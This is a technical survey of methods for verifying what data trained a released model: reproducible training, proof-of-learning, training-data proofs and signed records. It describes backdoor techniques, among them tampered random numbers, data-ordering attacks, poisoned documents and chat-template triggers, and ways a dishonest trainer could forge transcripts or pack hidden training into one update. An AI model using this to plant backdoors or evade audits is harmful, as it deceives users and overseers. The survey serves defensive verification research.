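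*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave an AI agent a more realistic test. The agent had to decide whether someone had fine-tuned a model for a harmful purpose, without being told what to look for. It could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests. The researchers used eight attacks, including backdoors, whose training data passed ordinary content moderation. The agent detected 56.2% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected 23.1% when it could only read the data, and 1.4% when it could only question the models. Published data therefore helped a lot, especially when the agent could use it to decide what to ask the model.

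The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because it rests on only 100 audits of harmless models, where a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the same agent detected just 6.2% of the attacks, while a version with fewer tools detected 45.3%.

A developer can publish a poisoned dataset without knowing it, since the poison may have come from a stranger's web page or a contractor who wrote fine-tuning examples. Publishing the data lets outsiders look for what the developer missed for as long as copies exist. Tools available a few years from now might detect a backdoor that today's tools miss, though people will have been using the model in the meantime.

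Somebody who traces a backdoor to particular pages may still not learn who planted it. A dishonest developer could post the pages on an obscure website and then collect them in its own web crawl. The developer could also leave the text clean and plant the backdoor through its choice of random numbers or the order of the data.

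## Can a training run be repeated exactly, and what would a match prove?

Even when a developer publishes all its training data, users have only its word that this data produced the weights. Someone could settle this by repeating the training with the same data, code and random seed, then checking whether the result matches the released file bit for bit. Programmers already use this kind of check on ordinary software to guard against hidden changes that nobody could find by reading the source code.

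### The compiler attack

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people mostly can't read. The compiler is itself a program, and an earlier compiler translated it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how an attacker can exploit this:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognizes the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it.
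2. Add a second change that makes the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes into any new compiler.
3. Compile this source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built from it still inserts the password. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

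Many software projects now aim for reproducible builds. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate an identical file. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that several people can then build the program separately and investigate any file that differs. This catches tampering with the binary, but not Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same malicious compiler gets the same malicious file.

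*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to catch that too. The method uses the suspect compiler A, its source code s and a second compiler T from somewhere else.

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A, which shows that the compiler can reproduce itself.
2. Compile s with T and call the result B. B's instructions differ from A's, because T translates differently, but B should do the same job, since both came from s.
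3. Compile s with B. If A is honest, A and B translate in the same way, so the result must be identical to A.

If A contains Thompson's attack, the third step produces a clean compiler that differs from A. The method fails only if T contains a matching attack. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the result.

### How far weights resemble a binary

Like a compiled binary, a model's weights are unreadable to people but were produced mechanically from materials that people can read. Unlike source code, though, a training set contains only examples and doesn't specify what the resulting model does. The earlier experiments with poisoned data that looked clean show how little a reader may learn from those examples.

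Diverse double-compiling also has no direct counterpart in training. It works because two compilers that do the same job give identical output, whereas two training programs that follow the same recipe usually produce different weights, and no second stage makes those weights match. An auditor therefore has to reproduce the developer's arithmetic exactly, including every rounding step.

### Why two honest runs differ

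Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16. Near 10¹⁶, neighboring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer has to round −10¹⁶ + 1 and gets −10¹⁶. The order of addition therefore changes the answer:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

Training uses fewer digits than this and adds up enormous numbers of terms. An AI chip divides each sum among thousands of small processors, then combines their partial results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different types of chip divide the work differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition.

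Parallel hardware can give repeatable results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and getting identical bits every time. Results differ when a program lets the order of its calculations vary, or when someone changes the type of chip, the number of chips or the amount of data processed together.

Each difference starts out tiny but can grow. If two runs use the same data and their weights differ by d, then after one training step of size η the difference is approximately

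d_new = (I − ηH) d

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. In directions where the loss curves downward, the difference grows at every step. For illustration, a difference that grows by 0.1% per step is about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. New rounding errors join it along the way.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how far apart such runs can drift. The researchers repeated the pretraining of a 150-million-parameter model from DataDecide, a set of research models for which Ai2 had released checkpoints. One seed reproduced the released starting weights exactly, but the later weights did not match. The distance between the researchers' run and Ai2's was about 82% of the distance between runs with different seeds. For two of the researchers' own runs, which used the same seed, code and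 settings, the figure was 79%. An auditor who saw only the mismatch with Ai2's weights could easily have suspected Ai2 of using different data.

### Methods that remove the differences

Major training frameworks have a deterministic mode, which forces a fixed order of operations on a given machine. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats this as separate from fixing the seed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning with a fixed seed alone did not repeat exactly, while deterministic mode made it repeat with no added overhead at that small scale. The deterministic run also differed from the ordinary one from the first steps, so a developer has to turn the mode on for the original training rather than leave it for an auditor to add later.

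Deterministic mode doesn't help an auditor who has a different type of chip. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by having the trainer compute in double precision and round to single precision after each operation. The rounding removes most errors, but when a value lies almost exactly between two single-precision numbers, one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer keeps a log of its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them in these cases. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights in complete training runs of ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and in fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

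The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the trainer has to log far more. For GPT-2, the compressed log took at least 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take more than 500 million gigabytes, even if V3 were as small as GPT-2.

Gensyn, a company that develops ways to train models on computers belonging to strangers, fixes the order of addition instead. In multiplying two matrices, each entry of the result is a separate sum. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, computes many entries at once but adds up the terms of each one in a fixed order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, combine RepOps with a procedure for settling disputes between two parties who ran the same training and got different weights:

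1. Each party sends a referee the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. The parties repeat that stretch of training with more frequent checkpoints until they reach the first training step on which they disagree.
3. They compare hashes of the operations within that step and find the first one that differs.
4. The referee computes that one operation and sees who was wrong.

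The procedure identifies the correct result if at least one party is honest. If both cheat in the same way, there is no dispute to settle.

| Method | Largest test | Hardware | Training time compared with ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | GPT-2 fine-tuning, 117 million parameters | One chip, three types | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |
| RepOps (2025) | Llama fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | One chip | 2.3 times |
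| RepOps (2026) | Open-1B pretraining, 1.6 billion parameters | 48 chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

The slowdown for Open-1B is larger partly because it was measured against a faster baseline. The 2025 tests compared RepOps with ordinary single-precision training, and the 2026 tests compared it with heavily optimized 16-bit training, which large developers are more likely to use.

### The largest run built for exact repetition

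Open-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, seems to be the largest language-model training run that outsiders can repeat bit for bit. Training on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and kept 48 H100 chips running for nearly 28 days, according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Gensyn published the training data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Its audit program repeats a step on one ordinary computer by doing each of the 48 chips' work in turn.

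Gensyn had to do more than fix the order of addition to get identical results on different chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice, so Gensyn chose one convention for all of them. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so Gensyn made the other chips do the same. The order of the documents depends on the seed and not on the number of chips. Each random number depends only on the seed and a position in a list, so it is the same whichever processor uses it.

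Repeating the whole run takes about 32,000 chip-hours, or more than three and a half years on one H100. Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work. If 810 volunteers each repeated a different 100-step interval between checkpoints, each would need about 40 hours on an H100. Gensyn had to restart its own run six times, and used hashes to check whether the steps it repeated matched the originals. It does not report a complete second run, so the complete repeats by Srivastava and colleagues remain the better demonstration, though their models were far smaller.

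The guarantee also lowers the model's quality. Open-1B averages 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, while Olmo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size, averages 61.5. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens, which it attributes to the slow software and its limited resources.

Larger companies have an incentive to make training repeatable because it helps them find bugs. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bit-for-bit comparison to debug large training runs at ByteDance. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, states that all computation, communication and data flow in its training framework are deterministic. The model has 560 billion parameters, nearly as many as R1, so exact repetition within one company's cluster may already be practical at that scale. But outsiders would need the data and a similar cluster to check this.

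### Reinforcement learning

R1's later stages would be harder to re-run, because the model writes its own training text. If one token changes, the rest of that answer may change too, along with its score and the next update to the weights. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers of 8,000 tokens to each question, and rounding changes one token in a million. Each question then involves 128,000 tokens, so about 12% of questions would have at least one altered answer. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, notes that reinforcement learning amplifies tiny numerical differences.

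In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The number of requests the generating program processes together can also change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect and got identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

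vLLM made its generating program match a training program bit for bit on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) does this even when the two programs divide the model among different numbers of chips, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) also matches different ways of dividing it. Exact repetition of reinforcement learning therefore looks like an engineering problem, though these demonstrations are far smaller than R1.

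A developer could instead save every answer the model wrote and publish the answers as training data. An auditor would not need to regenerate them, but would have to check that the model really wrote them, because the developer could have added its own. If models graded the answers, as some did in the final stage of R1's training, the developer would have to publish those models too.

### What a re-run of V3 and R1 would cost

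DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 puts the whole training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The revised report on R1 adds 147,000 hours, or $294,000, including R1-Zero. Repeating everything once would therefore cost about $5.9 million. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments, which an auditor wouldn't need to repeat.

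This estimate assumes that the auditor has the same chips and that deterministic mode barely slows training. With Open-1B's slowdown of 5.2 to 6.8 times, the re-run would cost $31 million to $40 million, and DeepSeek would have had to train the original in the same slow way. A government or a large company could afford the re-run at either speed. Repeating only the later stages would cost about 5% as much, but the auditor would have to take V3-Base on trust.

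Outsiders lack the materials to do any of this for the existing R1, and even DeepSeek may be unable to if it didn't fix the order of operations during training.

### What a match proves

If a re-run produces the released file exactly, the declared data, code and seed are enough to produce those weights. The developer is very unlikely to have added secret examples or edited the weights afterward, because either would almost certainly have changed the file. Successful replication can't rule out these changes.

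Take the user who sees a 5% chance of a backdoor, and suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points are for undeclared data or edits and 1 is for something in the declared materials. (These figures are invented too.) A match rules out the first possibility, so the chance falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

The remaining 1% includes poisoned examples in the published data and anything the run took as a finished input, such as another company's base model or text that another model wrote.

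Thompson's problem also applies to re-runs, because an auditor has to trust the software that performs them. If the developer and every auditor use the same compromised library, their results can match and all be wrong. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, which makes it harder for auditors to write their own version. But RepOps gives the same results on processors from several manufacturers, so an attack hidden in one manufacturer's hardware would show up as a mismatch with the others. A second library, written independently to the same rules for rounding and order of operations, would serve the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler.

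### Backdoors in the random numbers

A developer can also declare everything truthfully and still choose the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is enough to plant a backdoor in certain simple networks. Their main example has one hidden layer and sorts inputs x, such as loan applications, into two classes by the sign of

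Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and since

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term changes sign. The total changes sign too, so a rejected application becomes an accepted one. The key changes only a few of the input's numbers.

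Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can distinguish these numbers from honest random ones, if certain mathematical problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers assume. This holds even for an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A re-run with the same numbers would match exactly. The researchers give a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. That result assumes instead that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

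Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for language models. Training changes a language model's random starting weights over many steps, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive those changes.

Their other construction works for any classifier and doesn't use tampered randomness. It adds a hidden check to the network that changes the output only when the input contains a valid digital signature. If secure digital signatures exist, nobody without the secret key can find such an input. But someone who inspects the network might notice the check, and an exact re-run would expose it unless the declared code included the check.

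### Backdoors in the order of clean data

The order of the training examples is another choice that a developer usually leaves to chance. Suppose a model trains on batch A and then batch B. Let g be the gradient of each batch and H its matrix of second derivatives. Compared with the opposite order, the final weights differ by approximately

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

One swap has a small effect, but an attacker can arrange thousands of them. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) rearranged the training examples for small image and text classifiers, cutting one image model's accuracy from about 90% to as little as 26%.

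To plant a backdoor, the researchers had to change which images the model trained on, not just their order. They computed the weight update that images with a trigger pattern would cause, then searched for clean, correctly labeled images that would cause nearly the same update and trained the model on those instead. Although no training image contained the trigger, the most successful version of the attack made the model give the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of images with the trigger, compared with about 11% after normal training. The rate was 56% for an attacker without access to the model, and much lower for a less conspicuous trigger. The attack repeated some images and omitted others, so requiring every example to appear exactly once would block it.

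If a developer planted a backdoor by manipulating the order of the training data, nobody reading the dataset would find anything wrong with it. If the developer declared that order as a long list, an exact re-run would reproduce the backdoor and match the original model. Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that developers should show where the randomness in their training came from.

### Fixing the randomness in public

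A developer can give up its control over the random numbers in three steps:

1. It publishes a hash of the data, code and settings.
2. A public source then produces a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a lottery draw.
3. The developer uses this number as the seed, and a standard generator turns it into the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice.

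Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar defenses against their attack. For example, the verifier can supply the randomness, or several servers can generate it together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest.

Even an ordinary published seed makes both attacks much harder, because the developer can't make a standard generator turn it into thousands of numbers with a secret pattern. The developer can still try many seeds and keep the one whose result it prefers. Gensyn used 42, which is less suspicious than an unexplained number because many programmers pick it by habit.

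Searching through seeds could be worthwhile for a developer who wants a backdoor if runs are cheap, because the seed can determine whether the backdoor works reliably, as the four *SilentCall* runs showed. A public draw prevents this search only if the developer can't quietly start again. It could abandon a run, change one document, publish a new hash and wait for the next draw, so auditors would need a record of every attempt. Deriving the seed from the dataset avoids the wait, but the developer can then privately try small changes to the dataset to get different seeds.

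## Can a trainer prove which data was used without a full re-run?

Checking samples of a training run takes much less compute than repeating all of it. The trainer (the "prover") keeps a training transcript, which records the data in order, the code, the settings, the seed and regular checkpoints, and an outsider (the "verifier") checks parts of it. This leaves most of the run unchecked, and a backdoor may need only a tiny part of a run.

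### Re-running selected stretches

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method to settle disputes over who owns a model, because someone who steals a model has its weights but no record of training them. The method could also catch a contractor who returns false results from outsourced training.

The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples it used in between. The verifier then works through four steps:

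1. Test whether the starting weights look like ordinary random numbers. If the trainer started from an existing model, it must supply a transcript for that model too.
2. In each pass through the data, find the stretches between checkpoints in which the weights moved furthest.
3. Load the checkpoint W_t at the start of such a stretch and train for k steps on the recorded examples, which gives W′.
4. Accept the stretch if W′ is close enough to the trainer's next checkpoint:

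d(W′, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights. The threshold δ must be larger than the rounding noise in honest re-runs but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models.

When only a short stretch of training is re-run, the error is much smaller than the distance between independently trained models. When Jia and colleagues re-ran single training steps of ResNet-20, a small image model, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they re-ran all 78,000 steps without a break, it was 96%, so no threshold could have distinguished an honest re-run from an unrelated model.

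The verifier picks the largest weight changes because ordinary training changes the weights gradually, while a false transcript often contains a jump. Jia and colleagues wanted forging a transcript to take at least as much compute as training the model. That might deter a thief, but a lab that had planted a backdoor would have enough compute to train twice.

### Forged transcripts

The method soon fell short even of this aim. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged transcripts that passed the check and took much less computation than training. Such forgeries exploit the tolerance δ, because a recorded step that is small enough passes whatever data the trainer names. A forger who knows how the verifier selects stretches to check can also steer the selection. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably secure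 version until researchers better understand how deep networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists designing a version that withstands deliberate attack as an unsolved problem.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced data forging, in which a trainer keeps the genuine checkpoints but replaces some of the recorded examples with others that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies this to a model's owner who wants to deny having trained on a particular document. A lab could also use forging to remove poisoned documents from its transcript.

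Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether such transcripts would pass. They re-ran honest training steps ten times to measure the ordinary noise, then compared it with the error that forged examples caused. When they replaced every example in a batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in standard 32-bit training, which a careful verifier would notice at once. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training large models, the ratio fell to about 100. When they replaced only one example in a batch of 100 in that format, the error was either about equal to the ordinary noise or roughly ten times larger.

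Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries can't fool a well-informed verifier. This is less reassuring for backdoors, because hiding a few poisoned documents takes only small replacements, the kind that came closest to passing. But they also found that an example is easy to swap when the model already predicts it well, because it barely affects the weights. A poisoned document that teaches the model something new affects the weights more, at least at first, which helps the verifier. The largest model tested had 5.7 million parameters, so the tests don't show whether this holds for large language models.

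The verifier also has to choose δ without knowing how noisy the trainer's hardware was. With LeNet, another small image model, re-runs on the same type of chip differed by about 10⁻⁸, but an honest transcript from a different type of chip could be off by 10⁻⁶. If δ were 10⁻⁸, the verifier would reject that honest transcript. Raising δ to 10⁻⁶ would allow it, but would also allow forgeries with errors a hundred times larger.

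Training that gives identical bits on every chip, as Gensyn's RepOps does, avoids this choice because δ can be zero. A forger would then need different examples that cause exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues proved that no such examples exist for simple, fully connected networks trained on one example at a time. Larger batches can have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid images, because their pixel values are not whole numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers conjecture that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. Text should be similarly restrictive, since every token comes from a fixed list.

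### A stricter goal

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined what a verifier of training data needs. Let D* be the data that really produced the weights, and D the data the trainer declares. A proof-of-training-data is a procedure for which

P(verifier accepts) ≥ 1 − e₁ if D = D*

P(verifier rejects) ≥ 1 − e₂ if D ≠ D*

where e₁ and e₂ are small error rates. The second condition has to hold against every feasible way of cheating, including those that cost more than the training itself. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have met this standard. They offer a set of tests that make cheating harder. The trainer has to show the verifier its data, weights and code but doesn't have to publish them.

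The tests are part of a larger plan to verify that companies and countries follow agreed rules on large training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors do this by checking stored transcripts.

A trainer can deceive the verifier by finding a different dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights, or by inventing checkpoints that no training produced. Choi and colleagues have a separate defense against each.

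### A seed made from the dataset

To stop the trainer from finding a second dataset, Choi and colleagues take away its control over the random choices. The trainer must compute its seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a cryptographic hash, d₁ to dₙ are the training documents, and ∘ means joining the hashes end to end. The trainer chooses only r, a 32-bit number that lets it run several experiments on the same data. A standard generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document produces entirely different starting weights and a different order.

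The trainer therefore can't choose a starting point close to the finished weights and pass it off as random. It also can't write documents that push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix all the documents before it knows what the weights will be when each one is used. The rule also blocks the attack by Shumailov and colleagues that depends on rearranging the data. But r allows about 4.3 billion seeds for each dataset, so a trainer can still search for a favorable one.

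Choi and colleagues argue informally that no second dataset would lead to the same weights. Like the tests of shared ancestry, their argument relies on the arbitrary order of a model's units. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, and training is equally likely to end near any of them, depending on the starting weights. Someone who must use the starting weights determined by the hash has almost no chance of reaching the arrangement in the released file. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, and it fails for linear models, where training produces nearly the same weights from any starting point.

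### What a model briefly remembers

The defense against invented checkpoints relies on a small effect in training. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, which is lower the better the model W predicts a document d:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The held-out documents are the last ones in the order that the seed dictates, so the trainer can't choose them. If the model has a loss of 3.00 on those and 2.95 on d, then M is 0.05. The change from one checkpoint to the next is

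Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Δ should be larger for documents from the stretch of training just before checkpoint i than for other documents. The verifier needs only a small sample to test this. If the trainer lied about the order, each sampled document has an even chance of a Δ above the median for the whole training set. If 70 out of 100 are above the median, the verifier can be confident that the model had just seen most of those documents, because chance would produce a result at least that high only about 4 times in 100,000.

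A similar calculation gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. By definition, a tenth of the held-out documents have a Δ below the held-out 10th percentile. About a tenth of any skipped documents should also fall below that value. If only 1% of the declared documents do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%, of the declared documents.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

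For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

| False transcript | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Two different training runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the jump |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No peak in M where the declared data should have caused one |
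| Between 5% and 95% of a stretch's documents skipped | Too many documents with a low Δ |
| Undeclared documents added to one stretch | An unusually large movement of the weights, which re-running the stretch confirmed |

They also looked for the memory effect in three sizes of Pythia, whose developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the data. They found it, and it was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. It seemed to weaken toward the end of training, when the steps become smaller. EleutherAI had not prepared Pythia for such a test, so outsiders could probably run it on other models with public checkpoints and data order, such as SwaFlow.

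The new tests are cheap because the verifier only has to compute losses. It does so for four samples, each the size of 1% of the training data: the stretch's own documents at two checkpoints, other training documents and held-out documents. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same text, so the cost is

4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

of the original training. For DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run, this would be a little over $70,000. It does not include re-running suspicious stretches. For GPT-2, each of the 18 stretches would add another 5.6%.

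### Why small additions escape

The memorization test can't detect undeclared documents, since the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. In the GPT-2 experiments, only unusual movement of the weights revealed the added data. A trainer can avoid this movement by skipping one declared document for each undeclared one it adds, but it then risks failing the test for skipped data.

Choi and colleagues state that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet spot an inserted backdoor. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of a stretch, while Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.1% of one GPT-2 stretch. Re-running the right stretch might reveal them if the noise were low enough, but the verifier would not know which stretch to re-run. The method also misses small direct edits to the weights, and a trainer might disguise a large change by misreporting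 the size of its training steps.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on the complete dataset, which doesn't exist until training ends. The tests could therefore cover V3's pretraining, if DeepSeek had kept a suitable transcript, but not R1's reinforcement learning. How to tell whether a model was trained on a given piece of text is still a research question, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

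### Checking updates while training runs

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a paper from September, present a system that does the re-running during the training itself. A recording program runs beside the trainer's code and repeats about 1% of the updates as they happen, so the trainer doesn't have to store checkpoints for somebody else to use later. For every update, the program goes through these steps:

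1. Record short fingerprints of the weights, of the optimizer's state (the running averages that training algorithms often keep) and of the batch of data.
2. Let the trainer carry out the update, then record fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. Compute a random number from these records, which decides whether to repeat the update.
4. If the number selects the update, repeat it from the same starting point with the declared code and data, and compare the results.

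The trainer commits to a result before it learns whether the program will repeat the update. The program signs each record together with a hash of the previous one and uses each signing key only once. Altering or removing a record later would break the chain.

Recording all the weights after every update would be far too slow. The program instead multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns, and hashes the product θQ. A trainer who changes a row of θ by c without affecting this sketch needs

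cQ = 0

Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, such a change must alter at least l + 1 numbers in the row. When the program repeats an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. A change to most of the weights would probably fail this comparison. But if the sketch missed a change to only 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the comparison would have a 1 in 2 million chance of catching it. The proven guarantee is therefore weak against a change to very few weights, though such a change may not be able to do much. The researchers tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model in a way the sketch would miss, and the sketch detected every altered model they report.

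They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, each training step took at most 1.19 times as long and the chips used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Gensyn's exact method slowed training far more.

### Public data and public weights

When the training data is public, anyone can compare it with the fingerprints in the record. They can confirm that the declared documents went into training and, as far as the replays can show, that no others did.

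Even when only the weights are public, a user can check whether a text they already have was in the training data. The record contains a fingerprint of every passage of a fixed length, so the publisher of a benchmark could look up its test questions to see whether the model trained on them. But nobody can look up a poisoned document they have never seen. An open-weight developer could therefore use the system to refute a claim that it trained on test questions, but not to show that its private data contains no poisoned documents.

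In both cases the verifier needs the complete starting weights, and the system cannot detect a backdoor already in them. Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the declared update code, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data in it. The program must make its record during training, so DeepSeek could not produce one for R1 now.

### Spreading 250 documents or packing them together

Suppose that a trainer makes m false updates and that repeating a false update always exposes it. If the program repeats 1% of updates at random, the chance of catching the trainer is

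P = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

The result depends on the number of false updates and not on how much undeclared text they contain. For 250 undeclared documents it comes to:

| False updates | Documents in each | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 92% |
| 50 | 5 | 39% |
| 25 | 10 | 22% |
| 5 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 250 | 1% |

In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always caught inserted, removed and substituted text at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. But they spread these changes uniformly over the training, which is the easiest case for random replay, and a trainer who wants to hide changes has no reason to do that.

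The paper's appendix does not answer this objection. Its upper bound on the trainer's chance of escaping detection shrinks only as the number of false updates grows, and for a single false update the bound is at least 99%. The appendix also covers a trainer who repeats the whole run until no replay hits a false update. The verifier registers every attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure, and Liu and Sharma add that the trainer would need about 100 full runs on average. But with 250 false updates the trainer would need only about 12, and with a single one the first run would usually succeed.

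A dishonest trainer could train on 250 poisoned documents outside the record for as long as necessary, then enter the resulting weights as the outcome of a single update. This would get around the limits of an ordinary training step, in which the model might learn little from the documents and could forget them during the rest of the run. Nothing in the published procedure seems to limit how far one update can move the weights.

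Repeating more updates would take a lot of compute, since the program would have to repeat 95% of them to have a 95% chance of catching a single false one. Limiting how far each update may move the weights would probably help more. The trainer would then have to spread its hidden training over many updates, which random replay is good at catching. The program could also repeat the largest updates every time, as in proof-of-learning, along with the random ones.

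### A recorder on the trainer's own computer

The recording program runs on a machine that the trainer controls, yet it holds the signing keys, draws the random numbers and reports whether each replay matched. Liu and Sharma therefore distribute the program's central part in obfuscated form, scrambled to make it hard to understand or change. They assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or alter it without spoiling the record. A trainer who managed any of these could sign a flawless record of training that never took place.

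The evidence for this assumption is thin. The system has had no full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma asked a coding agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 to produce a valid but false record, and the agent had not succeeded after eight hours. A lab that owns the computer could keep trying for months, with better tools and with people who know the training code.

The paper's mathematical proofs assume a safer arrangement, in which cryptography shows that the recording program ran correctly. Liu and Sharma used obfuscation in the working version because it is faster. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a program on the trainer's machine. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for language models but cautions that its certificate is no general guarantee of safety or provenance.

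## Can secure hardware or cryptography certify training on secret data?

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs could give a verifier better reason to trust a training record than scrambled code could, without requiring the developer to publish its data. A digital signature is much easier to add to a release but certifies much less.

### Signatures on released files

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. A user needs to obtain the public key only once to check every later release. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, runs a project for signing models this way. But *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that tracking how a model was made requires other tools in addition to a signature.

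Another OpenSSF project, SLSA, defines a record of how a file was built, which some developers have begun to use for fine-tuned models. The record is only as reliable as whoever writes it. A developer that runs its own training can sign a false one, so a signature identifies the file without proving how it was built. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) raises the same problem with model cards, the descriptions that accompany released models, because publishers can lie in them.

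The signature also has to cover more than the weights. Most chat models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the format the model was trained on. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates, not the weights, so that a trigger phrase in the user's message added a hidden instruction. Across 18 models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, while answers to prompts without the trigger did not measurably change. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files.

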